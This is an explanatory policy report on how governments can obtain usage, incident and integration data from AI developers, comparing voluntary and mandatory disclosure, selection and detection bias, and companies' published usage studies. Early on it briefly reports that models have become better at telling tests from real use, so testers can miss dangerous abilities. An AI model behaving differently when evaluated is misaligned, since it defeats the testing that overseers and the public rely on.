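# Voluntary and mandatory collection of post-deployment information from AI developers, and the selection bias of cooperative disclosure

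## What developers know after release, and how governments can obtain it

Post-deployment information is information about an AI system that arises once it is in use, namely which businesses have built it into their products, what people do with it, and what goes wrong. The developer, the company that builds the underlying model, usually knows much more of this than any government does. A government can ask companies to share the information voluntarily or pass a law requiring them to. The choice affects what the government learns, because the companies that answer a voluntary request may differ from those that ignore it.

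Testing a system before release does not fill the gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. Even a perfect test would leave a lot out. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that risks depend on how a system interacts with people, society and the other tools that people connect to it. For example, a laboratory test reveals very little about what happens when recruiters across a country start using a model to screen CVs.

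A Canadian case shows that a developer can know things about its users that the authorities don't. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026), OpenAI had not told the police because the activity fell below its own threshold for a referral. Governments mostly want aggregate figures rather than tips about individuals, but the company also chooses which of those figures to share unless a law specifies what it must report.

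### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort post-deployment information into three kinds. The first, integration and model use, covers who has built a model into which systems. A government might ask how many requests a model handles in each industry. If most of a country's hospitals or power companies depended on one model, a single fault could affect all of them at once, and a regulator would want to know about that dependence beforehand. Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote in *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the only sources for this information were then high-level surveys and traces of online activity.

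Application use is what people do inside a particular product. The obvious figure to ask for is the number of requests for each purpose, such as screening job applicants, therapy, or medical questions. A regulator with limited staff could then start with the uses that are both common and consequential.

Information about incidents and impacts covers harms, near-misses and wider effects such as changes in employment. It includes the number of accounts closed for misuse, which some developers publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. This nearly eightfold rise is hard to interpret, because misuse may have grown, the number of users may have grown, or the company may have got better at catching offenders. The total also combines serious misuse, such as planning a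 fraud, with breaches of the rules on where Claude is available.

The main reason to collect the three kinds of information together is that a count of incidents is hard to interpret without a figure for use. Fifty reported incidents would be alarming for a product with a thousand users but unremarkable for one with a hundred million. Stein and colleagues call the combination "interconnected" monitoring, and they want governments to tie it to specific remedies, such as a change in a model's safeguards.

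They list nine data points that a government could start with, each with a drawback. The drawback of misuse statistics is that a company required to report how much misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard. Besides misuse statistics and the breakdowns by industry and purpose, the list contains the following.

| Kind | Figure | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model use | Number of users and total volume of requests | Directing research towards widely used applications | Coarse; a survey may do as well |
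| Integration and model use | Volume of requests by region | Comparing local AI use with economic outcomes | May reveal market gaps to competitors |
| Integration and model use | Minutes of downtime per month | Limiting harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes downtime down |
| Application use | How far applications use tools such as a web browser | Judging how much systems can do on their own | The choice of tools may be proprietary |
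| Application use | Anonymised chat logs from consenting users | Studying sycophancy, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing are not a typical sample |
| Incidents and impacts | Reports of incidents | Preventing repeats and responding to crises | Cost of compliance; difficulty of defining an incident |

### Who holds what

A single company may not have all of this information. Between the developer and the user there can be a host, which runs the model on its servers, and an application company, which builds the product. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. The language-learning company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives its learners' data. OpenAI also processes that data as the host, but its customers expect it not to pry into their data. The French developer Mistral has had Microsoft host its Mistral Large model,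 an arrangement in which Microsoft, rather than Mistral, handles the traffic.

How much a developer can see depends on the host's rules. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers other companies' models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS controls. Developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to what customers type and receive, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, AWS stores all of this traffic for up to 30 days so that software can search it for abuse, with an exemption for some business customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page adds that the company does not share the stored material with the developer. A government that wanted a breakdown of what Bedrock customers write to Claude would therefore need to ask AWS rather than Anthropic.

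Application companies have the richest data on use, but they have reasons not to share it. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, mention privacy rules, fear of competitors and contracts that do not provide for sharing. They also describe how an incident reaches the developer. A user has to notice the problem and report it to the application company, which has to verify it and pass it on. The developer then has to work out whether the model was at fault. They found that without agreement on who handles each step, companies tend to shift responsibility to one another.

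Information about use is even harder to obtain when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who downloads them can run the model. If a business runs the model on rented cloud servers, the cloud company still handles the traffic. If it uses its own machines, neither the developer nor a cloud company can see the use. The users of such a model are spread over many small installations, and each operator knows only about its own, so a government has nobody to ask for the total. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest research into digital fingerprints that would help to trace open models after release, though they treat log monitoring by the developer as technically infeasible for now.

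### From goodwill to legal duty

Governments can apply more or less pressure to whoever holds the information. With the least pressure, a company publishes figures without being asked, as Anthropic does with its count of banned accounts.

Governments can also request information informally. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned of regulation if the company did not change its practices. OpenAI said it would tighten its safety measures and had set up a direct line to the police. No law required these commitments, but the company faced the threat of one, so goodwill alone probably does not explain its response. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press's *Feds’ AI bill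 good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). In late September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in its autumn sitting. It was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill already introduced or a separate law, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

A signed agreement is more formal but not necessarily more binding. Australia and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic said it would share data from its Economic Index, a set of statistics on how people use Claude, to help track the spread of AI and its effects on jobs. The published memorandum (Australian Government, 2026) lists natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services as sectors of particular interest. It does not specify which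 figures Anthropic will share or when, and the parties wrote that it "is not intended to have legal effect".

The voluntary channel is any route through which a company can give information but can refuse without legal penalty. It includes publication, informal requests and agreements of this sort.

When a government agency sends named companies a compulsory request for information, they must answer by law. Competition authorities can make such requests of AI companies, although Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that they did so mostly when examining mergers. Britain's statistics office can also compel businesses to fill in surveys.

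Under a standing reporting duty, the law requires every covered company to report certain events or figures without being asked, either when they arise or on a fixed schedule. The European Union's AI Act contains such duties for performance data (Article 72) and serious incidents (Article 73). A company can disclose some information voluntarily and other information because the law requires it. For example, the web page where Anthropic publishes its count of banned accounts also links to reports it must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Those reports cover only some features of its Claude.ai service.

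### Selection bias and the case for each channel

Selection bias is the error that arises when those who supply information differ systematically from those who do not. If a gym surveys members as they arrive to learn how often its members exercise, it will overestimate the answer because it misses the members who never come, no matter how many people it surveys at the door.

Suppose a government asks ten developers of equal size for their rate of serious incidents. Four reply, and their average is 2 per million users. The other six would have averaged 7. The government concludes that the rate is 2, but the true average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5. The error of 3 is the share of companies that did not reply (0.6) multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages (5). A government will generally know the share that did not reply, at least if it knows which companies exist, but it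 cannot know the difference without the figures it failed to get. It may not even know the direction of the error, since a company might stay silent because its record is bad or because it is small and has nobody to fill in the form. Companies that do reply also choose which facts to give, which creates a related problem called selective content.

Stein and colleagues argue that voluntary cooperation is less burdensome and more flexible than mandatory disclosure. A government can start at once, change its questions as it learns, and build on existing arrangements, such as the agreements under which leading developers let the British and American AI safety institutes test models before release. But cooperation depends on good relations, so it "may incur a selection bias", and the companies that tell the government most may not be representative. The paper supports this point with a 2004 law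 review article on regulation, not measurements of AI companies, so it is best read as a well-founded expectation.

Some evidence from 2024 suggested that developers would volunteer little information. Stein and Dunlop wrote that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntary information-sharing with public bodies. Pratt and Tanjaya looked at twelve developers in November of that year and found none that systematically reported AI incidents to a third party, and little sharing of usage statistics. Agreements like Australia's have come since, but they do not clearly cover embarrassing facts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that developers are unlikely to share near-misses that could hurt their reputation, however much they are encouraged to. It concludes that some compulsory disclosure will probably be necessary.

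Compulsion brings broad compliance, which Stein and colleagues think may be essential where safety is at stake. But it usually requires legislation and officials who know enough to ask for the right thing, and governments turn to compulsion when they know too little. Stein and colleagues propose that governments work in rounds, requesting a data point, analysing the response, judging whether it was useful, and then asking a better question. They suggest starting cheaply, by collecting accounts of AI harm from public sources. Voluntary requests could also help with this exploration, even if the companies that respond are unrepresentative. A government can learn which questions are sensible from four cooperative developers, though it won't learn the answers for the other six.

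Stein and colleagues name four difficulties with both channels: privacy, cost, independence and misuse. People tell chatbots intimate things and expect them to stay private, so a government that wants conversations rather than aggregate figures needs users' consent or reliable ways of anonymising the data. Stein and Dunlop also warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom. Somebody has to pay for the monitoring, and the work can be of low quality when industry does. Independent researchers need both money and access. Attackers can also use some of the information, such as a detailed account of how a company catches them.

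Companies will probably object most often that the usage figures are commercially sensitive, because a breakdown by industry or region would show competitors where the unserved customers are. Stein and colleagues answer that limited publicity might be good for competition, and that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring. Payment companies already share data that looks at least as sensitive. They regularly give Britain's statistics office anonymised figures on card payments, which it uses to publish economic indicators.

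## Why companies that volunteer information differ from those that stay silent

Stein and colleagues base their warning about selection bias on *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson. The article is about how American regulators get information from the industries they oversee, and many of its examples come from chemicals, tobacco and cars. What one company reveals can lead to rules for all its competitors, and nobody can take the information back. If one asbestos manufacturer tells the government about the hazards of its product, the other manufacturers face the consequences too. Companies in an industry therefore share an interest in staying silent, and one that volunteers information usually has a particular reason for doing so.

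### The information game

Coglianese and colleagues model the problem with two firms, each of which either stays silent or reveals what it knows about the industry. In the simplest version, the firms are alike. Each cell of the table gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A reveals** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

If A expects B to stay silent, A earns 10 from silence and 8 from revealing, so it stays silent. B reasons the same way, and the regulator learns nothing. But if A expects B to reveal, A earns 6 from revealing and 0 from silence, so it reveals too. With these payoffs, A does better by revealing whenever it thinks the chance that B will reveal is above one in four.

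Now suppose that new rules would hurt B less than A.

| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **A reveals** | 8, 0 | 4, 6 |

B earns more by revealing, regardless of what A does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if A is silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A reveals. A can work this out, so it reveals as well and gets 4 instead of 0. Both firms end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

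A firm can gain from regulation of its own industry if the regulation raises its competitors' costs more than its own. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds ten dollars to one firm's cost per unit and twenty dollars to its competitors'. The first firm comes out ahead unless customers respond to the higher prices by buying much less.

One real example is S.C. Johnson, the wax company. In the 1970s, aerosol makers were trying to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), propellants that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from all its products, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. Few of its aerosols contained CFCs, because it had learned to use water-based propellants two decades earlier, so a ban would cost it far less than it would cost its competitors.

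S.C. Johnson's information was true and useful, but the company was about the worst in the industry for estimating what a ban would cost. Other volunteers in the article had similar motives. Large makers of dietary supplements shared information with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because they hoped for rules that would restrain less scrupulous competitors. Leading firms sometimes cultivate regulators so that practices they already follow become mandatory for everyone. By the same logic, an AI developer that already has an expensive team for detecting abuse has the most to gain from telling a government how much abuse such a team can catch.

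Other firms can retaliate against one that discloses information. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after it cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to delay its construction projects. In the second table, if retaliation took 2 points from B for revealing alone, its payoff would fall from 11 to 9, and silence would again be its best choice as long as A stayed silent. Regulators can encourage disclosure with confidentiality, public recognition or lighter enforcement, but firms that disclose don't always get such rewards. The tobacco company Liggett released documents about the industry's efforts to hide the hazards of smoking and wanted special treatment in a legal settlement, but failed to get an exemption, largely because the other companies closed ranks.

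Selection can also come from the rules about who qualifies for a reward. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration runs a voluntary programme that exempts member workplaces from routine inspections and, in return, gives the agency a detailed look at how they manage safety. The programme had more than 1,000 member sites by 2004. Members must have a strong safety record, so the agency learns a lot about good practice but not from the workplaces with the most accidents.

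Coglianese and colleagues nevertheless advise regulators to look for a willing source before resorting to compulsion. An agency that compels disclosure has to know what to ask for, and companies rarely supply more than the exact answer. A cooperative source will answer follow-up questions, explain the background and look for more information if needed. For example, when the FDA was building its case for regulating tobacco in the 1990s, its laboratories spent weeks testing cigarettes for added nicotine and found nothing useful. Industry informants helped much more, and one confirmed that the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco existed. The agency had no power to inspect cigarette factories, but the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show its team around one, the first any of them had entered.

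The paper recommends compelling disclosure from the start if the matter is urgent or no willing source is likely to exist. It also describes compulsion as suitable when a regulator wants to confirm something it already suspects. Its case for cooperation is persuasive when a government wants to understand how an industry works, but much weaker when the government wants an average or a rate. The paper warns that findings from voluntary surveys and site visits may not generalise, because firms may be most eager to volunteer when they differ from their competitors.

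### Why silence doesn't expose the worst firms

A government might try to treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a separate 1981 article by Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, suspicion of silence leads every firm to disclose. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose each firm's safety quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, so the true average is 0.5. Each firm knows its own number, can prove it at no cost, and wants others to think as highly of it as possible. If all the firms stayed silent, people would rate each one 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would disclose its number. The remaining firms would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. Then the firms above 0.125 would do the same, and so on, until only the worst firm had nothing to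 gain by disclosing. If this worked in practice, a voluntary request would produce the same answers as a compulsory one, and there would be no selection bias.

It stops working if disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. The cost might be staff time, legal advice or the value of the figures to a competitor. Put it at 0.2 on the same scale, so that a firm of quality q gets q − 0.2 by disclosing. If all the firms below some threshold t stay silent, they average t/2, and this is what people assume about a silent firm. A firm exactly at the threshold gets the same payoff either way:

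t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4.

Firms above 0.4 disclose and average 0.7, while firms below 0.4 stay silent and average 0.2. A government that looked only at the disclosures would estimate the industry average at 0.7, when it is actually 0.5.

If the cost fell to 0.1, the threshold would drop to 0.2 and the disclosed average to 0.6. In this example, the overestimate equals the cost of disclosure whenever that cost is below 0.5. Making a request easier to answer therefore reduces the bias.

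In this example, people correctly infer that the silent firms' average quality is 0.2, but they can't tell a firm at 0.05 from one at 0.35, which a regulator would want to do when deciding whom to inspect. The inference also depends on knowing the cost of disclosure and how much quality varies across the industry, and a government asking AI developers for information for the first time knows neither.

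Unraveling also fails if a silent firm may have nothing to disclose, a possibility Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but only half of the firms have measured their safety and outsiders can't tell which half. A firm that disliked its result can hide among those that never measured. Firms that did measure then disclose only if their quality is above about 0.41, which is also the average quality of all silent firms. Only 29% of all firms disclose, and their average quality is 0.71.

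Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the silent firms that know their results as riding "on the coattails" of those that don't. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article, notes that assuming the worst of every silent firm is inappropriate when sellers may have no information. A government faces the same uncertainty with AI developers. If a company publishes nothing about users who become emotionally dependent on its chatbot, it may be withholding an alarming study or may never have done one.

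People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game. A sender held private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. The researchers also recorded what each player believed about the other.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average.

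Suppose that in the example disclosure is free and every firm knows its quality, but people assume that a silent firm has a quality of 0.3. Every firm below 0.3 then gains by staying silent. These firms average 0.15, half of what people assume, while the firms that disclose average 0.65. People need feedback to correct this overestimate, which is a particular problem for governments. Players in a laboratory experiment can learn the truth after each round, but an official may never find out what a silent company was hiding.

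### How large the bias is

A short formula gives the size of the error in all these cases. Let Y be a firm's quality, and let D be 1 if the firm discloses and 0 if it doesn't. P(D) is the share of firms that disclose, and E stands for an average over all firms. The average among the firms that disclose is E[YD] / P(D). The covariance of Y and D, a measure of how closely disclosure goes with quality, is E[YD] − E[Y] × P(D). Dividing the covariance by P(D) therefore gives the gap between the disclosed average and the true one:

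bias = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, D) / P(D).

In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.2, E[YD] is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and E[Y] × P(D) is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The covariance is therefore 0.12, and dividing it by 0.6 gives a bias of 0.2, as before. Multiplying the share of silent firms by the gap between the two groups' averages gives the same answer: 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2.

The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula, so asking a thousand companies instead of ten reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged if the same kinds of company reply. A high response rate doesn't guarantee an accurate average either. If the decision to reply is unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero, and even a 10% response rate gives the right average, apart from random error. If only the worst 10% of firms don't reply, the 90% response rate gives an average of 0.55 instead of the true average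 of 0.5.

The covariance between disclosure and safety can also be negative, for example if the silent companies are mostly small and safe. Disclosure theory predicts a positive bias because it assumes that firms stay silent to protect their reputations, but some have more mundane reasons.

The replies alone don't show how companies' willingness to reply covaries with what they would report. Occasionally another source supplies the missing figures, as it did for researchers studying a voluntary US registry of greenhouse gas emissions. Without such a source, a government can still work out how far off its estimates could be.

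Suppose 60% of firms disclosed, their average quality is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the quality of the other 40% is unknown. If all the silent firms were at 0, the true average would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If they were all at 1, it would be 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.82. The true average must lie between these worst-case bounds, and no statistical technique can narrow them without more data or an assumption about the silent firms.

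Assuming that silent firms are on average no better than those that disclosed lowers the upper bound to 0.7. The stronger assumption that no silent firm is better than the worst firm that disclosed, at 0.4, lowers it to 0.58. Both assumptions are true in the example, but a safe company without the staff to reply would make the stronger one false, and enough such companies would make the other false too.

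Incident rates are harder to bound because they have no natural maximum. If four of ten equally large developers report an average of 2 serious incidents per million users, the average for all ten can't be below 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. But it could be any amount above that, and safety regulators worry about high rates.

The distance between the bounds is proportional to the share of companies that don't reply, so following up with them is worthwhile. Coglianese and colleagues describe a voluntary survey of about 1,800 water systems that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran in 2000. The EPA posted questionnaires to about 1,200 medium and large systems but sent consultants in person to 603 small ones. The response rate was 90% for the small systems and 69% overall, which implies a little under 60% for the systems surveyed by post. Small operators presumably have the least time for a survey,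 so the visits probably made a big difference. For a quantity that runs from 0 to 1, the bounds are 0.1 apart at a 90% response rate and 0.4 apart at 60%.

### Choosing which facts to give

So far we have assumed that each firm discloses either everything or nothing. Coglianese and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge that it leaves out selective disclosure and spin. The choice of which facts to disclose can mislead a government even if every company takes part.

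Suppose each firm has five measures of safety, unrelated to one another and each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If every firm publishes only its best measure, the published figures will average about 0.83, although the average over all measures is 0.5. The response rate would not reveal this bias, because every firm has responded. The published average rises as firms have more measures to choose from, reaching about 0.91 with ten.

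Outsiders often don't know what a company tracks internally, so they can't tell what it left out or adjust for the omission. An AI developer might publish the number of accounts it banned but not the number of complaints it received, and few readers would notice the gap.

A government can reduce selection bias by asking every company for the same list of figures. This helps even when answering is voluntary, because the government can see which questions a company left blank. A legal duty goes further by requiring the company to answer them.

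### What compulsion does not cure

Coglianese and colleagues write that mandatory reporting may overcome selection bias because companies with unfavourable information have to report as well. But they also write that demands for information can be unpopular, and that US law requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before they put identical questions to more than ten people or companies. They add that officials will notice if a company doesn't answer, but will find it hard to show that an answer is incomplete.

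Regulators can miss a lot of information even when the law requires companies to disclose it. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to give the EPA any scientific studies they have done on toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to do so, they submitted 11,000 old studies. Some blamed unclear rules and denied that they had been hiding anything.

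Companies can also be selective when the law requires them to disclose information. The drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell Oraflex in the United States. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths there by the time Lilly pleaded guilty and had to withdraw it. Penalties discourage such omissions, but how much depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low when the regulator can't check the figures independently.

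Honesty alone doesn't make companies' reports comparable. Suppose a law requires two AI companies to report every incident they know about, and both obey it. A careful company has 100 incidents in a year and finds 90% of them, so it reports 90. A careless company has 400, finds 20% and reports 80. The careless company looks slightly safer from the reports, although it had four times as many incidents. This is detection bias, which arises because companies that look harder for problems find and report more of them.

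Changes in a company's detection rate also distort trends. If the careless company hired more investigators and found half of its incidents, its reports would jump from 80 to 200 with no change in safety. Anthropic's nearly eightfold rise in banned accounts is ambiguous for the same reason. A regulator that knew each company's detection rate could recover the true totals by dividing reports by that rate (90 / 0.9 = 100 and 80 / 0.2 = 400). But a company can't easily work out its own rate, because it would need to know how many incidents it had missed.

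A regulator that ranks companies by their reports would therefore punish the careful company and give both companies a reason to look less hard. Stein and colleagues raised this worry about misuse statistics. Economists have a more general version, in which the duty to disclose itself discourages companies from gathering the information they would have to report.

### Disclosure duties and the incentive to investigate

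In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms don't initially know how much harm their products will cause, but each can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by firm. Consumers know how harm is distributed across products but can't see whether a particular firm has investigated. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that investigates publishes its result when the harm is lower than consumers expect from a silent firm, and otherwise stays silent. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish whatever it finds.

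Firms gain more from investigating their products when they are free to stay silent about the results, because they can disclose only the good ones. Investigating also helps them avoid suspicion, since consumers can't distinguish a firm that hasn't investigated from one that has something to hide. Under a disclosure duty, consumers assume that a silent firm has no information, so a firm that doesn't investigate no longer faces this suspicion.

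In the earlier example, where half of the firms had measured their safety, measuring is worth nothing to a firm under a disclosure duty. It can expect an average rating of 0.5 whether or not it measures, because good and bad results balance out. If it may stay silent, it can publish any result above 0.41 and hide the rest, whereas a firm that hasn't measured is rated 0.41. Measuring is then worth about 0.17, and a firm that can do it for less will do so. The value under a duty is exactly zero only because the example is simple. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so information keeps some value even under a duty.

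Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Firms must reveal the bad news they have when disclosure is mandatory, but more of them investigate when it is voluntary, which brings out more good news. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Which system is better also depends on liability. If firms must compensate consumers for all harm, regardless of fault, consumers no longer need to care about the risk, and in the basic model the two systems give the same result.

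This argument against disclosure duties is weaker than it first appears, at least for a government that wants to hear about harm, because the extra information that reaches the public under the voluntary system is all favourable. However, the model leaves out one important benefit of investigation. A developer that finds a fault in its chatbot can fix it without telling anyone, so if a duty discouraged it from looking, its users could be worse off.

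An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. Shavell also found that people investigate more when they may keep the results to themselves, but treated much of this extra effort as waste. Some information is only foreknowledge, which helps its holder strike a better bargain but creates no value for society. Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know, while buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, because otherwise they might not look for information that would benefit society.

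Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure depends on what the two sides know at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that if owners know more about an asset than buyers do even before investigating it, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal and voluntary disclosure can be more efficient. AI developers know more than their customers from the start, so Shavell's argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

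A disclosure duty would probably discourage AI companies from gathering some kinds of information more than others. Companies that charge for each request have to count requests to bill their customers, so they would keep counting if a government asked for the totals. But a company can do without a study of whether long conversations with a chatbot worsen some users' mental health, and the results could embarrass it or be used in a lawsuit. If a government relied on a disclosure duty alone, companies could commission fewer such studies.

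One possible remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that reported information will not be used, or not fully used, against whoever reports it. Aviation has long experience with this. Another is to require companies to investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure duty would do no damage if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but officials rarely know enough to do that. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and require no test of how long the brake cables last.

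## Usage reports that AI companies publish by choice

Some AI companies voluntarily publish statistics on how people use their products. In August 2024, *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, found that no major AI company had released meaningful figures on patterns of use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since done so. But each company covers only its own customers, decides what to count and leaves out some of its products. As a result, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for the share of use that is programming differed by a factor of about eight in 2025.

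### OpenAI's studies

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is based mainly on one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. Software removed personal details and language models then sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

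Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% would be about 50 million a day.

The sample excluded business and education accounts, banned accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. Most of these exclusions make sense for privacy, but they remove many of the people a safety regulator would worry about most. An account like the one OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting would not be in the sample. The study is therefore a good guide to how ordinary adults use ChatGPT, but a poor guide to misuse or use by teenagers.

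OpenAI turned the study into a regular series, Signals, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) page now runs to September 2026. The first release used 100,000 messages a month and applied differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the statistics that they reveal little about any single message. OpenAI set the amount of noise by calculating how far one message could move the results. A message could count towards at most 21 sets of statistics, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so its largest combined effect was √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.9. Noise on that scale has little effect on a worldwide share but can noticeably change the figure for one topic in a small American state.

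In August 2026 OpenAI added figures for individual countries, so many governments can now look up how their residents use ChatGPT without asking the company. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion and reported that images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

Signals still excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, and the company acknowledges that Signals probably underrepresents business and technical use. Excluding Codex can also distort trends. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The technical share of ChatGPT messages could therefore fall because programmers have switched to Codex, even if they are using more AI than before.

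*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It compares how many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) Codex and ChatGPT each produced. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens that individuals received from the two products. On business accounts, 17.3% of users had tried Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

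The paper also shows how much the result depends on the type of average. Among engineers with business accounts, the average person got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, yet Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens that these engineers received. Both figures are correct, but the second gives more weight to heavy users. If nine engineers each get 10 tokens from ChatGPT and a tenth gets 900 from Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex's share of the total is 91%. A labour ministry that wants to know how many people have changed the way they work needs the average share per person, while an agency worried about how much work now depends on Codex needs its share of the total.

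### Anthropic's and Microsoft's studies

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index. Its editions used to rely on one-week samples, and the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered 5 to 12 February. According to The Decoder, that sample contained a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and the interface businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Coding was the top use, at 35%.

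For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. A single week can mislead because usage changes over time. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

The privacy method resembles OpenAI's. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what kind of output it produced, and the researchers see only totals for groups of conversations. Explanations were the most common output in June, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The Index includes business traffic only if it goes directly through Anthropic,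 so it would omit a hospital that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. Anthropic warned that the sample doesn't represent the general population, because some people are more likely than others to finish a survey and because the company had excluded infrequent users. OpenAI, by contrast, found that people with typically feminine names made up over half of the ChatGPT users whose gender it could infer. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a government that saw only Anthropic's survey might conclude that few women use AI.

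Microsoft's researchers have published at least two studies of Copilot, the company's general chatbot. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations from the first nine months of 2024 and found that people mostly wanted help gathering information and writing. A larger study, published in December 2025, used 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, leaving out business and education accounts, and found that health was the leading topic on phones. Neither study covered GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's separate tool for programmers, so they can't show what share of the use of Microsoft's AI products is for programming.

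### How much AI use is programming?

The published answers run from 4% to 37%.

| Source | Data | Activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to mid-2025 | Programming | 4.2% |
| Anthropic's early 2025 study, as cited by Chatterji and colleagues | Work-related Claude conversations | Programming | 33% |
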